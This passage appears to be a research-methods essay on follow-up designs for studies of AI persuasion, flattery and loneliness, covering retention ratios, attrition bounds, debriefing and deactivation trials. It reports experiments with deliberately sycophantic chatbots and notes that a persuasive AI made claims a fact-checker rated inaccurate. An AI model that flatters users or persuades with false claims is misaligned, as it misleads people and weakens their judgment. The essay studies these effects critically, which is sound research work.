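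Finally, the control group can get a weaker version of the treatment. For example, in a trial where the treatment group gives up chatbots for weeks, the control group can give them up for one day, so that both groups think they are in a study of abstaining. This makes the difference between the groups smaller. If the weaker version has half the effect of the full one, the difference is halved, and the study needs about four times as many people to detect it.

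## Follow-ups: does the effect of one conversation last?

Right after a chat, participants have the AI's arguments fresh in mind and may want to please the researchers. Both influences can be gone by the next morning, so researchers have to contact the same people again to find out how much of the effect remains.

### The retention ratio

The usual summary of a follow-up is the retention ratio:

retention ratio = effect at follow-up / effect measured immediately

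If an AI moves opinions by 10 points compared with a control group, and the groups still differ by 4 points a month later, the ratio of the later effect to the initial one is 0.4. Both numbers have to be differences between treatment and control, because everyone's opinions may drift in a month. They should also come from the same people, because the ratio can change if some participants drop out.

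Dividing by a small number makes the ratio very unstable. Suppose two studies each measure every effect to within 1 point either way:

| | Immediate effect | Effect after a month | Ratio | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large first effect | 10 ± 1 | 4 ± 1 | 0.4 | 0.27 to 0.56 |
| Small first effect | 1.5 ± 1 | 0.6 ± 1 | 0.4 | −0.8 to 3.2 |

The ranges are slightly too wide because they assume the worst error in both effects at once, but the contrast between the studies is real. In the second study, the effect might have vanished, reversed or tripled. Researchers should therefore always report both effects with their intervals, and leave out the ratio if the first effect could be zero.

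The ratio can also be too low for reasons unrelated to forgetting. If researchers pay for a follow-up only when the first result looks impressive, they will tend to pick studies in which chance exaggerated the effect. Demand effects can also inflate the first result. If 3 of the first 10 points came from participants being polite, the real effect fell from 7 to 4, and the ratio should be 0.57 rather than 0.4.

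The ratio suits opinions better than acts, because an act such as an apology can't fade once it's done. Suppose that after a week, 40 percent of people who talked to an affirming AI have called their relative, compared with 50 percent of the control group, but after two months 60 percent of each group have called. In this case the AI delayed some calls but prevented none. For acts like this, it is clearer to report the share of each group that has acted by each date.

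### Why one follow-up date is not enough

An effect that falls from 10 points to 4 in a month may be on its way to zero, or it may have dropped quickly and then stayed put. These two invented curves agree on day 0 and day 30:

steady fading: effect after t days = 10 × 0.4^(t/30)

quick drop to a stable remainder: effect after t days = 4 + 6 × e^(−t/3)

| Day | Steady fading | Quick drop |
|---|---|---|
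| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 9.4 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 7.4 | 4.2 |
| 30 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 90 | 0.6 | 4.0 |

A campaign that talks to voters three months before an election gets almost nothing in one case and 4 points in the other. Researchers can't distinguish the two cases with a single follow-up on day 30.

Research on older media has found that effects fade at different speeds. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, review one study in which about half of the effect disappeared within ten days and the rest lasted up to a month. In studies of campaign advertising and highly polarized issues, the effects faded rapidly and only a little remained. In Baum and colleagues' own experiments, the effect of a short partisan article or video could last up to a week.

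The dates in the table would make a reasonable schedule. A follow-up on day 2 can detect a quick drop in the effect, follow-ups on days 10 and 30 can show whether the decline is slowing, and one on day 90 can show whether the remaining effect is stable. The last follow-up should be at least as late as the decision the study is meant to inform.

Each additional survey reminds people of the conversation and may refresh its effect. Participants may also remember their last answer and repeat it to seem consistent. One solution is to survey everyone on days 0 and 90, and randomly assign each person to one of the three dates in between. Another group could skip the middle survey, to show whether it changes the answers on day 90. Fewer people answer on each middle date under this design, so the study needs more participants. People also drop out when surveys are frequent. Baum and colleagues started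 one experiment with 7,393 people, surveyed them weekly, and had 4,526 left in the third wave.

### Political opinions after a month

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest study of AI persuasion with a follow-up. British adults rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with an AI that argued for one side, and rated the statement again. A month later, the researchers followed up with people from the first of the three experiments who had talked to GPT-4o or read a 200-word message it had written.

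| | Immediate effect | After a month | Ratio | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First chat | 8.80 points | 3.17 points | 0.36 | 0.24 to 0.48 |
| Second chat, on a wider range of issues | 8.99 points | 3.75 points | 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.52 |
| Written message | 6.05 points | 3.00 points | 0.50 | 0.23 to 0.76 |

The intervals are not from the paper. They come from a standard approximation, where e₁ and e₂ are the two effects and s₁ and s₂ their standard errors:

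standard error of the ratio ≈ ratio × √[(s₁/e₁)² + (s₂/e₂)²]

This treats the errors in the two effects as unrelated. The same people answered both times, so the true intervals are probably somewhat narrower.

Straight after the session, the chat was 2.9 points (41 percent) more persuasive than the written message. Over the month, that lead shrank by 2.8 points (interval 0.5 to 5.2), to almost nothing, though the estimates are too rough to exclude a remaining lead of a point or two. Still, the immediate results would have misled a campaign choosing between a chatbot and a leaflet a month before the vote.

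Few studies have followed participants for much longer. In the comparison of AI with expert persuaders, about 14 percent of the AI's effect remained after 5 to 10 months. If an effect kept shrinking to 40 percent of its size every month, only 1 percent would be left after five months. Effects therefore seem to fade more slowly over time, although the two studies used different models and issues.

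### Where "about a third" comes from

Lin and colleagues contacted the participants in their American election study again more than a month later. The published version, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, reports that about a third of the effect remained. The initial effects were small. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, they were almost 4 points on a 100-point scale for Harris voters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot and about 2.3 points for Trump voters who talked to a pro-Harris one. A third of 2.3 points is less than one point.

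To get more precision, Lin and colleagues estimated how well the change in each person's rating right after the chat predicted the change by the follow-up, adjusting for the rating before the chat. A coefficient of 1 would mean that the changes lasted completely, and 0 that they vanished. The coefficient was 0.34 (0.23 to 0.44). They had preregistered this method without the adjustment, which they added later. In tests on simulated data, the adjusted version detected a lasting effect in 85 percent of scenarios, compared with 41 percent for a plain comparison of the two groups at follow-up.

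Random errors in people's ratings can look like lasting persuasion. If a voter's real preference stays at 50, but she carelessly marks 46 before the chat, 51 after it, and 50 a month later, her rating rises by 5 points and is still up by 4 at the follow-up. It then seems that 80 percent of the AI's effect lasted, though the AI had no effect. Adjusting for the first rating reduces this error but doesn't remove it. If all three ratings were the same unchanging preference plus small random errors of equal size, the coefficient would be just under 0.5 even if nobody had been persuaded. The simulations could not reveal this because their ratings before and after the chat contained no random error. Running the same calculation on people who had chatted about a neutral topic would show how large the coefficient gets without persuasion.

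A plain comparison of the two randomly assigned groups avoids the problem. It estimated that 26 percent of the original effect on candidate preference remained, which was not distinguishable from zero. The groups still differed in how many people said they would vote for Harris (by 3.0 points, interval 0.4 to 5.5), but not in how many said they would vote for Trump (0.0, interval −2.6 to 2.6). A commentary on the study, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, takes the one-third figure as evidence against the suspicion that the shifts were volatile and inconsequential. That may be right, but the comparison of the randomly assigned groups is too imprecise to confirm it. A referee of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* also pointed out that the researchers had not measured any real behavior at follow-up, such as turnout or donations.

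### Conspiracy theories, humility and vaccination

Some effects seem to fade much less. In the best-known case, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), participants described a conspiracy theory they believed in, and GPT-4 argued against the specific reasons they gave. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average and had not detectably risen again two months later.

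*Just the Facts* (2026) replicates the immediate drop in belief. Belief fell by 14.6 points out of 100 after a dialogue, compared with 1.4 points in the control group. Of the people who started above the middle of the scale, 23 percent ended below it, compared with 1.5 percent of controls. A single tailored message, with no back-and-forth, also lowered belief by 10.3 points more than the control. The immediate effect is therefore solid, but its persistence needs its own replications. These could also test whether the effect of the single message lasts as well as that of the dialogue.

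Baum and colleagues suggest that persuasion is short-lived when people are likely to encounter conflicting information in their everyday lives. This might explain why a changed belief about a conspiracy lasts when a changed political opinion fades. Voters in an election year encounter conflicting information daily, while someone who has given up a theory about the moon landing may not hear about it again for months. A study could test this explanation by using the same AI for both kinds of topic and following up on the same dates.

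In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, Mahjabin and Baten (2026) tried to make people more willing to accept that they may be wrong. They randomly assigned 400 Americans to a 12-minute conversation about intellectual humility with GPT-4.1, or to one of the same length about health care, pets or firefighters. Participants rated six statements, such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong", from 1 to 7. The conversation about humility raised the average rating by 0.187 points, and the effect was again 0.187 points after 14 days. The researchers report a retention ratio of 1.02 and no detectable decay.

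The estimate behind "no detectable decay" is imprecise. The interval for the change between the two dates runs from a loss of 0.091 points to a gain of 0.092, so the true ratio of the later effect to the earlier one could be between about 0.5 and 1.5. The AI had also spent 12 minutes teaching participants what intellectual humility is and why it is good, so they could easily guess which answers were wanted, and they could still remember the lesson two weeks later. A behavioral test, such as whether they look up evidence against their own opinion, would be more convincing, though the researchers argue that good tests of this kind barely exist.

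A vaccination trial shows how a follow-up can change the ranking of treatments. In *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials and Parental HPV Vaccination Intentions*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain whose children had not, as far as the parents knew, received the vaccine against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. The parents saw no message, read government health materials for at least three minutes, or chatted for three minutes with GPT-4o, which used either its default style or a shorter, more conversational one. They then rated how likely they were to have their child vaccinated within a year. The trial's 2025 preprint details the follow-ups.

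| Compared with no message | Immediately | Day 15 | Day 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government materials | d = 0.53 | Higher intention | d = 0.17 |
| Chatbot, default style | d = 0.48 | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| Chatbot, conversational style | d = 0.33 | Higher intention | No detectable effect |

After the first session, the default chatbot looked nearly as good as the government materials and better than the conversational chatbot. By day 15, it was the only treatment without a detectable effect. This doesn't prove that the two chatbots differed on day 15, since one result may have narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance while the other narrowly passed it. But someone choosing a chatbot based on the first-session results would have had little reason to expect the day 15 results.

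None of the treatments detectably increased the number of children whose parents reported a vaccination. By day 45, 82 children across all four groups had been vaccinated, too few for the trial to detect anything but a large difference. Day 45 was also early to count vaccinations, because the parents had been asked about the next twelve months.

### A moral shift that seemed to grow

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (April 2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, reported an effect that got stronger after the conversation ended. They had 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong judge eight short scenes, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After four of the scenes, participants discussed the scene with a chatbot that tried to change their rating. After the other four,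 the control condition, they chatted about harmless topics such as cats and dogs. Each chat lasted five minutes. Participants rated each scene again right after the chat, and 47 of them rated the scenes a third time two weeks later.

The abstract gives values of Cohen's d from 0.74 to 1.58 right after the chats and from 1.04 to 2.07 two weeks later. (The results section has 2.27 instead of 2.07.) These are the average ratings:

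| | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Control scenes (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

In the two weeks after the chats, ratings moved by a further 0.23 points in the strict condition and 0.17 in the lenient one. Neither change was statistically significant, so chance could explain the growth. The control ratings also fell by 0.17 points over that period, so the lenient effect relative to the control scenes was about 0.47 points on both dates.

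The rise in Cohen's d depends on how one calculates it. Dividing each change by the pooled standard deviation of the two sets of ratings gives 0.95 for the strict condition on both dates, because people's ratings had become more spread out by the follow-up. In the lenient condition, d still rises, from 0.58 to 0.69.

The more serious problem is that the chatbot always pushed people toward the middle. It argued for leniency when someone's first rating was above 5 and for strictness when the rating was below 5. Ratings tend to move that way anyway, because an extreme first answer is often extreme partly by chance. This effect, called regression to the mean, would hardly appear within five minutes, while participants still remember their first answer, but it could easily appear after two weeks, when it would look exactly like persuasion that grows with time.

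The average control rating hides this drift because high ratings that fall cancel out low ratings that rise. Teng and colleagues therefore split the control scenes by their first rating. Between the chat and the follow-up, control ratings that had started above 5 fell significantly, while ratings in the lenient condition did not. They take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. It also means the gap between persuaded and comparable control ratings shrank.

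Some of the effect probably did last. The immediate shifts are hard to explain by regression to the mean, since control ratings barely moved within the session. But discussing a scene for five minutes may soften people's judgments even if the chatbot doesn't argue for either side, and the control chats can't rule this out because they were about something else. A better design would have everyone discuss the scenes and randomly assign the chatbot to argue for strictness or leniency, regardless of the first rating. Regression would then affect both groups equally.

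The growth could also be real, since participants may have kept thinking about the scenes or discussed them with friends. Psychologists have looked for such delayed "sleeper effects" since the 1940s, and Baum and colleagues note that recent work has found them only in limited circumstances. Two weeks of data from 47 people are not enough to establish another such circumstance.

### People who do not come back

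Attrition, the loss of participants before the study ends, threatens every follow-up. If equal numbers and kinds of people leave both groups, the comparison is still fair, but it covers only the people who stay. If the losses differ between the groups, the comparison may be wrong. For example, an AI that tells people they were right might annoy those who know they weren't, who might then ignore the second survey.

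Suppose researchers assign 1,000 people to an affirming AI and 1,000 to a neutral one. A month later, 850 people from the affirming group return, and 30 percent of them say they have apologized. In the neutral group, 900 return, and 40 percent say they have.

| | Affirming AI | Neutral AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Returned | 850 | 900 |
| Apologized, among those who returned | 255 (30%) | 360 (40%) |

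The plain difference is −10 points. But 50 more people returned from the neutral group, and they may be unusual. Lee bounds, named after the economist David Lee, show how much this could matter. They rest on the assumption that the affirming AI drove some people away but didn't cause anyone to return who would otherwise have left. In that case, the neutral group contains about 50 people whose counterparts in the affirming group are missing. Researchers can't identify them, so they remove 50 people in the two most extreme ways:

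- If all 50 had apologized, 310 of the remaining 850 apologized, or 36.5 percent. The effect is 30 − 36.5 = −6.5 points.
- If none of the 50 had apologized, 360 of the remaining 850 did, or 42.4 percent. The effect is 30 − 42.4 = −12.4 points.

The effect is therefore between −6.5 and −12.4 points among people who would have returned whichever group they were in. Sampling error widens this range to roughly −2 to −17. The affirming AI still seems to have reduced apologies, even after accounting for the people who didn't return.

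The assumption may fail, because flattery could drive some people away and make others keener to return. The people who return could then differ between the groups even if the return rates are equal. Without any assumption about who left, anywhere from none to all of the 150 people missing from the affirming group might have apologized, and likewise for the 100 missing from the neutral group. The effect on all 2,000 people could then be anything from −20.5 to +4.5 points. Reducing attrition by sending reminders and paying people properly helps more than any calculation afterwards.

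Studies have handled missing people in several ways. In the election study, 16 percent did not return, so Lin and colleagues repeated their analysis as if these people had gone back to their original opinion. This lowered their estimate of what remained from 0.34 to 0.25. Mahjabin and Baten had complete data for 172 of 200 people in the control group and 174 of 200 in the treatment group. The similar numbers are reassuring, but different kinds of people may still have left each group. Teng and colleagues found no significant difference between the six people they lost and the 47 who returned, though with only six people they were unlikely to find one.

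### When to tell participants the truth

Researchers normally debrief participants at the end of an experiment, explaining what it was about and correcting anything misleading. When there is a follow-up, debriefing people before it may end the effect being measured, but waiting until afterward leaves them acting on bad advice in the meantime. Studies of quarrels that are still going on have the same problem.

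One option is to debrief people immediately and measure how much of the effect remains later. Hackenburg and colleagues did this, so the 36 to 42 percent of the effect that remained after a month did so despite the debriefing. Users of a real product aren't debriefed, so the effect on them might last longer. Immediate debriefing was easy to justify in this study because a fact-checking model rated about a fifth of the AI's claims as inaccurate, and people shouldn't be left with false information for the sake of a survey.

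Researchers can also tell participants at the start what the AI will try to do. Participants in the election study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia reports, so the researchers had less to reveal afterwards. This approach suits studies of open persuasion but not of flattery, since people who expect flattery may discount it.

Researchers can also delay only part of the explanation, correcting false facts on the first day but revealing the hypothesis and the other condition after the last survey. The consent form can say that a full explanation will follow on a certain date, so that people agree to wait for it. A short delay is acceptable for minor matters, provided that an ethics committee approves and participants can reach someone if the advice causes trouble. It wouldn't be acceptable for advice about stopping a medicine or leaving a marriage.

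If a delay is acceptable, researchers can randomly debrief half of each group on the first day and the other half after the follow-up. Suppose affirmation lowers the share of people who apologize by 10 percentage points with late debriefing and by 3 with early debriefing. The 10-point drop estimates the effect on users whom nobody warns. The smaller drop would suggest to later researchers that debriefing on the first day undoes most of the harm but not all of it.

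The conflict disappears if the treatment contains nothing to correct. A company can compare two honest versions of its chatbot that it would be willing to release, and truthfully tell participants that they will use one of them. It can then wait three months before explaining the difference.

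## Trials that last weeks: adding AI and taking it away

To study effects that build up with repeated use, researchers have to change how people use AI for several weeks, which they can do in three ways. In an assigned-use trial, participants talk to AI on a schedule, and researchers randomly assign each person a version of it. In an encouragement design, researchers ask or pay a randomly chosen group to use AI in a certain way, while the other participants carry on as usual. In a deactivation experiment, researchers take AI away from a randomly chosen group of people who already use it.

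Trials of all three kinds have measured loneliness, and their results seem to conflict. British adults who used a friendly AI for a month ended up about as lonely as those who used a cold one. French adults whom researchers asked to talk to AI every day became lonelier. American ChatGPT users who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely.

### A month with a friendly AI

Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each person talked to one of five versions of the AI, which were steered to range from cold and formal to warm and friendly. A random half discussed their feelings and personal concerns, and the other half debated British policy. After each conversation, participants rated the AI from 0 to 100.

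In the first session, people found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people gradually found the friendly AI less engaging and the cold one more engaging. A company that chose a version based on first-session ratings would have overestimated the friendly AI's later advantage almost threefold. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the versions at any point.

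Attachment moved in the opposite direction. Every Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. Over the month, sadness was 6 points higher for the friendly versions than for the cold ones, and the gap widened slightly. Sadness also rose for every version, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose both the AI and a daily task that paid £12 an hour. Everyone lost the money, so the gap between versions is better evidence of attachment than the overall rise.

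People who had talked to a friendly version also rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. But the friendly AI had no detectable effect on emotional health, or on a combined measure of loneliness and social ties (0.04 standard deviations, interval −0.02 to 0.10).

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking for the AI and their sadness at losing it rose or fell. About 23 percent liked the AI less but missed it more, which the researchers describe as signs of dependency. This isn't a reliable estimate of how many people became dependent, because ratings vary from week to week and some people would fall into every category even if nobody really changed. The comparison between randomly assigned versions of the AI is more useful: for every 23 people who got a friendly version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed this pattern.

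The researchers ran a second trial to measure the effect of repeated conversations. In it, 1,506 people from the same pool had a single session and answered a survey about a month later. At the end of each trial, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. After the month of conversations, 44 percent did, and the odds were twice as high as after a single session.

Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other, which weakens this comparison. Someone who agrees to talk to an AI every weekday for a month may have liked chatbots more to begin with. Recruiting everyone for the month and then randomly giving some of them only one session would fix this.

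### Three weeks of flattery

In a three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, a challenging one or no AI. The researchers chose conversation topics where the user had done or was considering something questionable, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Flattery is more likely to do harm in these conversations than in a chat about recipes, so the results may not apply to everyday use.

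People who used the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral one (d = 0.20). The two groups spent about the same amount of time with others (d = −0.03). The sycophantic AI therefore seems to have made people less satisfied with their social interactions without reducing the time they spent with others.

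The researchers had preregistered satisfaction as an exploratory measure, not a main outcome. Of their four main outcomes, three showed no detectable difference between the sycophantic and neutral AI: feeling understood by other people, accepting that one may be wrong, and rating oneself above average. The fourth was whether people would rather take a personal problem to the AI or to friends and family. Both groups preferred friends and family, but the preference was 0.37 points smaller with the sycophantic AI. The more outcomes a trial measures, the more likely it is that at least one will differ by chance, so the satisfaction result needs to be replicated in a trial with satisfaction as the main outcome.

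Cohen's d is also harder to compare across studies when a trial measures each person repeatedly. For the preference between AI and people, the researchers divided the difference by the standard deviation of participants' averages over the weeks, which gave d = 0.19. Averages vary less than single ratings, so the same difference would give a smaller d in a single survey. The difference in points is a better basis for comparison with a one-session study.

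Dropout is a problem mainly for comparisons with the group that had no AI. About 16 percent of people in the AI groups dropped out, compared with 10 percent of those without AI. The paper reports no significant difference in dropout across conditions, but its test results (a chi-squared of 2.05 and a p-value of 0.36) fit a comparison of three groups, presumably the three kinds of AI. If all four groups started at about the same size, chance would rarely produce the gap between AI and no AI. Finishing was also harder in the AI groups because it took twelve conversations instead of two surveys.

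### Why heavy use is not a randomized dose

For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues ran a four-week trial with 981 people. They randomly assigned each person to type to a chatbot, speak with one that had a neutral voice or speak with one that had an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these assignments had a significant effect on loneliness, socializing with real people, emotional dependence on AI or problematic use. But participants could choose how much to chat, and those who chatted more fared worse.

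The link between more chatting and greater loneliness doesn't establish that chatting makes people lonelier, because nobody randomly assigned the amount of chatting, and a lonely person has more reason to chat and more free evenings for it. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes evidence of influence in both directions. Lonelier people were more likely to turn to chatbots for company later, and chatbot use may then have increased their loneliness. The researchers surveyed about 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. Repeated surveys show which change came first, but they can't rule out that something else, such as losing a job, caused both.

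Adjusting for people's loneliness at the start of a trial helps only partly. Someone whose partner leaves in the second week will become lonelier and may chat more with the AI, and researchers can't predict either change from the first survey.

A related mistake can bias even a comparison between randomly assigned groups. In the March 2025 version of their paper, Fang and colleagues adjusted for how many minutes people used the chatbots when estimating the effects of the different types. But the type of chatbot can itself change how long people chat. Suppose a voice has no effect on loneliness but makes a chatbot more fun to use. In this invented example, half of each group is lonely, and all the lonely people chat a lot. The voice also gets half of the others in its group to chat a lot.

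| | Text | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50 of 100 lonely (50%) | 50 of 100 lonely (50%) |
| People who chat a lot | 50 of 50 lonely (100%) | 50 of 75 lonely (67%) |
| People who chat little | 0 of 50 lonely (0%) | 0 of 25 lonely (0%) |

The voice appears to prevent loneliness among people who chat a lot only because it added cheerful people to that group. The top row, which compares everyone as assigned, gives the correct answer. The revised version of the paper reports no significant effects of the assigned chatbots, and that is the result to rely on. To learn what more chatting does, researchers have to randomize how long people chat, for example by assigning them to 5 or 30 minutes a day.

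### A chatbot, a stranger or a diary

Researchers can also compare AI with something else that people might do. *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot with two alternatives among 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, each student texted with a supportive chatbot, texted with another student or wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

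The University of British Columbia's summary of the trial, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), reports that only the students who had texted another student were less lonely after the two weeks. The chatbot did no better than the journal, although it expressed more empathy than the human partners. Metko reports in the newsletter BrainPost that both kinds of texting reduced negative mood compared with the journal. A trial that measured only mood would therefore have found the chatbot helpful.

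All three groups had a small daily task, so the journal is a fair control for the chatbot. The chatbot and student groups are harder to compare because the student pairs first met in person, and part of their advantage may come from that meeting.

The researchers also left the chat rooms open for another week and made using them optional. Students were more than twice as likely to keep writing to their human partner as to the chatbot. This was an easy way to learn what people would do without a schedule, which assigned-use trials don't otherwise measure.

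### Asking people to talk to AI

In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) used an encouragement design. They asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The full sample was 12,365 people, according to Osmonbekov's *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (2026).

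The research plan *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026) left open whether talking to AI would help people sort out their feelings or make them brood, and whether it would encourage them to see their friends or replace those friends.

The request substantially increased the use of AI for personal and emotional matters. The group that received it became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood than the control group, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov adds that the group spent less time with friends and family, even though they rated their conversations with AI as pleasant.

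These are intention-to-treat effects. The researchers compare everyone whom they asked with everyone whom they did not ask, including people who ignored the request:

intention-to-treat effect = average among those asked − average among those not asked

People asked to use a chatbot count as part of the treatment group even if they never open it, because those who follow such a request for a month probably differ from those who don't. They may be more conscientious or have fewer evening plans. Comparing only them with the whole control group would bring back the selection bias that random assignment had removed.

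A health agency would want to know the intention-to-treat effect before advising lonely people to try a chatbot, since some of them would ignore the advice. This effect can be very small and still be statistically significant in a trial of this size. The plan assumed that 8,000 people would finish, enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. On a loneliness scale from 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of 2.5, that would be 0.15 points.

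Someone deciding whether to talk to an AI wants to know what the conversations do to people who have them. Researchers estimate this with a division:

effect on compliers = intention-to-treat effect / difference in uptake

Compliers are people who talk to the AI if asked and don't otherwise. Suppose that 60 percent of those asked have regular personal conversations with AI, compared with 10 percent of the control group, and that the request raises average loneliness by 0.06 standard deviations. The effect on compliers is then 0.06 / (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.12 standard deviations. The request changed the behavior of only half the people, so that half must account for the whole effect, and the effect on them must be twice the average.

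The division assumes that the request affects loneliness only by getting people to talk to AI, which is known as the exclusion restriction. This may be false in the French trial. Being asked to discuss their feelings every day can remind people that they live alone, even if they never start a conversation. If that raised loneliness by 0.02 standard deviations throughout the group, the conversations would account for 0.04, and the effect on compliers would be 0.08 instead of 0.12. Giving the control group a journal, as in the student trial, would reduce this problem. The division also assumes that the request didn't make anyone less likely to talk to AI.

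The result also depends on measuring uptake correctly. Fréget and colleagues planned to ask people at the end on how many days they had talked to an AI, and did not collect the conversations. If a third of the 60 percent in the example reported conversations that never took place, the real difference in uptake would be 30 points and the effect on compliers 0.20. The intention-to-treat effect would not change. Because uptake is measured in days here, the researchers could also divide the intention-to-treat effect by the extra days of conversation to get an effect per day. Multiplying that by 28 would assume that the last conversation has as much effect as the first.

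Even a perfect estimate for compliers doesn't cover the 10 percent in the example who would talk to AI without being asked, and who include the heaviest users, the people others worry about most. Since everybody chose their own AI tool, the trial also can't show whether flattery or anything else about the AI's manner caused the effect. And the plan had only two surveys, one at the start and one after about 28 days, so the trial can't show whether the added loneliness remains once people stop talking to AI.

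### Taking AI away

An encouragement design works best when many people don't yet use AI in the way the researchers want to encourage, and such people are becoming rarer. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for 14 days or for one day. The one-day break was meant to reduce demand effects and keep the control group from dropping out.

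An extension in the participants' Chrome browsers blocked 36 web addresses of AI services. It also checked the list of recent conversations in each person's ChatGPT account, which includes those held on a phone. Someone who used Gemini on a phone could still go undetected. Participants in the treatment group had a reason to hide such use, because they received an $80 bonus only if they complied. The control group's bonus was $5.71.

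Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the treatment group than in the control group. Participants in the treatment group also reported meeting more people in person and having more social support. Their general well-being and working hours did not detectably change. These participants had mostly used ChatGPT for practical purposes, and only about 3 percent of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of ChatGPT. In about 42 percent of the written answers, however, participants reported little or no change in their social life.

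The bonus could explain part of the result, since a person with $74 more to spend can go out more often, or at least expect to. A trial could test this by paying some of the control group $80 as well.

Of those who completed the final survey, 81 percent of the treatment group had obeyed the ban throughout, and 92 percent of the control group had complied for their single day. Dividing the 0.10 effect by 0.81 gives an estimate of about 0.12 for people who fully complied. This estimate would be too high if partial compliance also reduced loneliness, because the exclusion restriction would then fail. Zhao and colleagues classified a person as non-compliant after a single message, so someone who first messaged an AI on day 12 had still spent eleven days without it.

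The researchers accepted only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, so the estimate excludes anyone whose job depends on AI and probably many of those most attached to it. Reversing the sign of the estimate also doesn't give the effect of starting to use AI. A person who has asked ChatGPT for advice for two years may have stopped calling the friend she used to ask, and two weeks without AI may be too short to revive that friendship.

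### Did the effect of the break last?

Two weeks after the break, the treatment group was still less lonely than the control group, by 0.16 standard deviations. This is larger than the earlier 0.10, but the two intervals, which run from about −0.30 to −0.03 and from −0.19 to −0.01, overlap so much that they give no reason to think the effect grew. The people who answered had also changed:

| | 14 days without AI | 1 day without AI |
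|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 306 | 319 |
| Completed the survey at the end of the break | 263 (86%) | 237 (74%) |
| Answered the follow-up two weeks later | 233 (76%) | 209 (66%) |

The difference in pay is an obvious explanation for the gap. It could also have made the groups less alike. People in the control group who kept answering surveys for little money may have had more free time, and perhaps less company, than those who left.

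Zhao and colleagues handled missing answers with full-information maximum likelihood, which uses every answer that participants gave. This method assumes that people who left resemble those who stayed, after accounting for the recorded information about them. As a check, the researchers gave more weight to remaining participants of the kinds that tended to drop out, and the estimates were similar. But they did this check for the end of the break, and the claim that the effect lasted depends on the follow-up, when more people were missing.

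A rough calculation shows how much the uneven losses could matter. If the treatment group had returned at the control group's rate, about 200 people would have answered instead of 233, so roughly one in seven of those who answered is "extra". These extra people could account for the whole difference in loneliness only if they were about 1.2 standard deviations less lonely than the other returners in their group who started out equally lonely, which would be extreme. If they were only 0.3 standard deviations less lonely, the effect would shrink from −0.16 to −0.12, and its interval would just include zero. Worst-case trimming bounds would run from about −0.35 to +0.02, even before allowing for sampling error. Some lasting reduction in loneliness is still the most likely explanation, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that the break changed people's social lives while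 it lasted.

It is also unclear whether the treatment group had gone back to AI. They reported using it much less than the control group did (by 0.43 standard deviations for time spent). Among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or minutes. The estimate for minutes is too imprecise to rule out a drop as large as the reported one, but the number of sessions was measured more precisely and barely differed. The treatment group may have cut down on other AI services, or they may have remembered the break and underestimated how much they had gone back to chatting.

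The remaining effect could therefore come from continued lower use or from something that outlasted the break, such as renewed contact with friends. To tell which, researchers could make sharing the logs a condition of joining the trial and pay both groups well for the follow-up.

### Why the loneliness results differ

One more result seems to contradict the French trial. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2026), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that people felt less lonely right after talking to an AI companion, in a study that followed them for a week. Placing the estimands side by side shows how little the trials have in common:

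| Trial | What changed | Compared with | When | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
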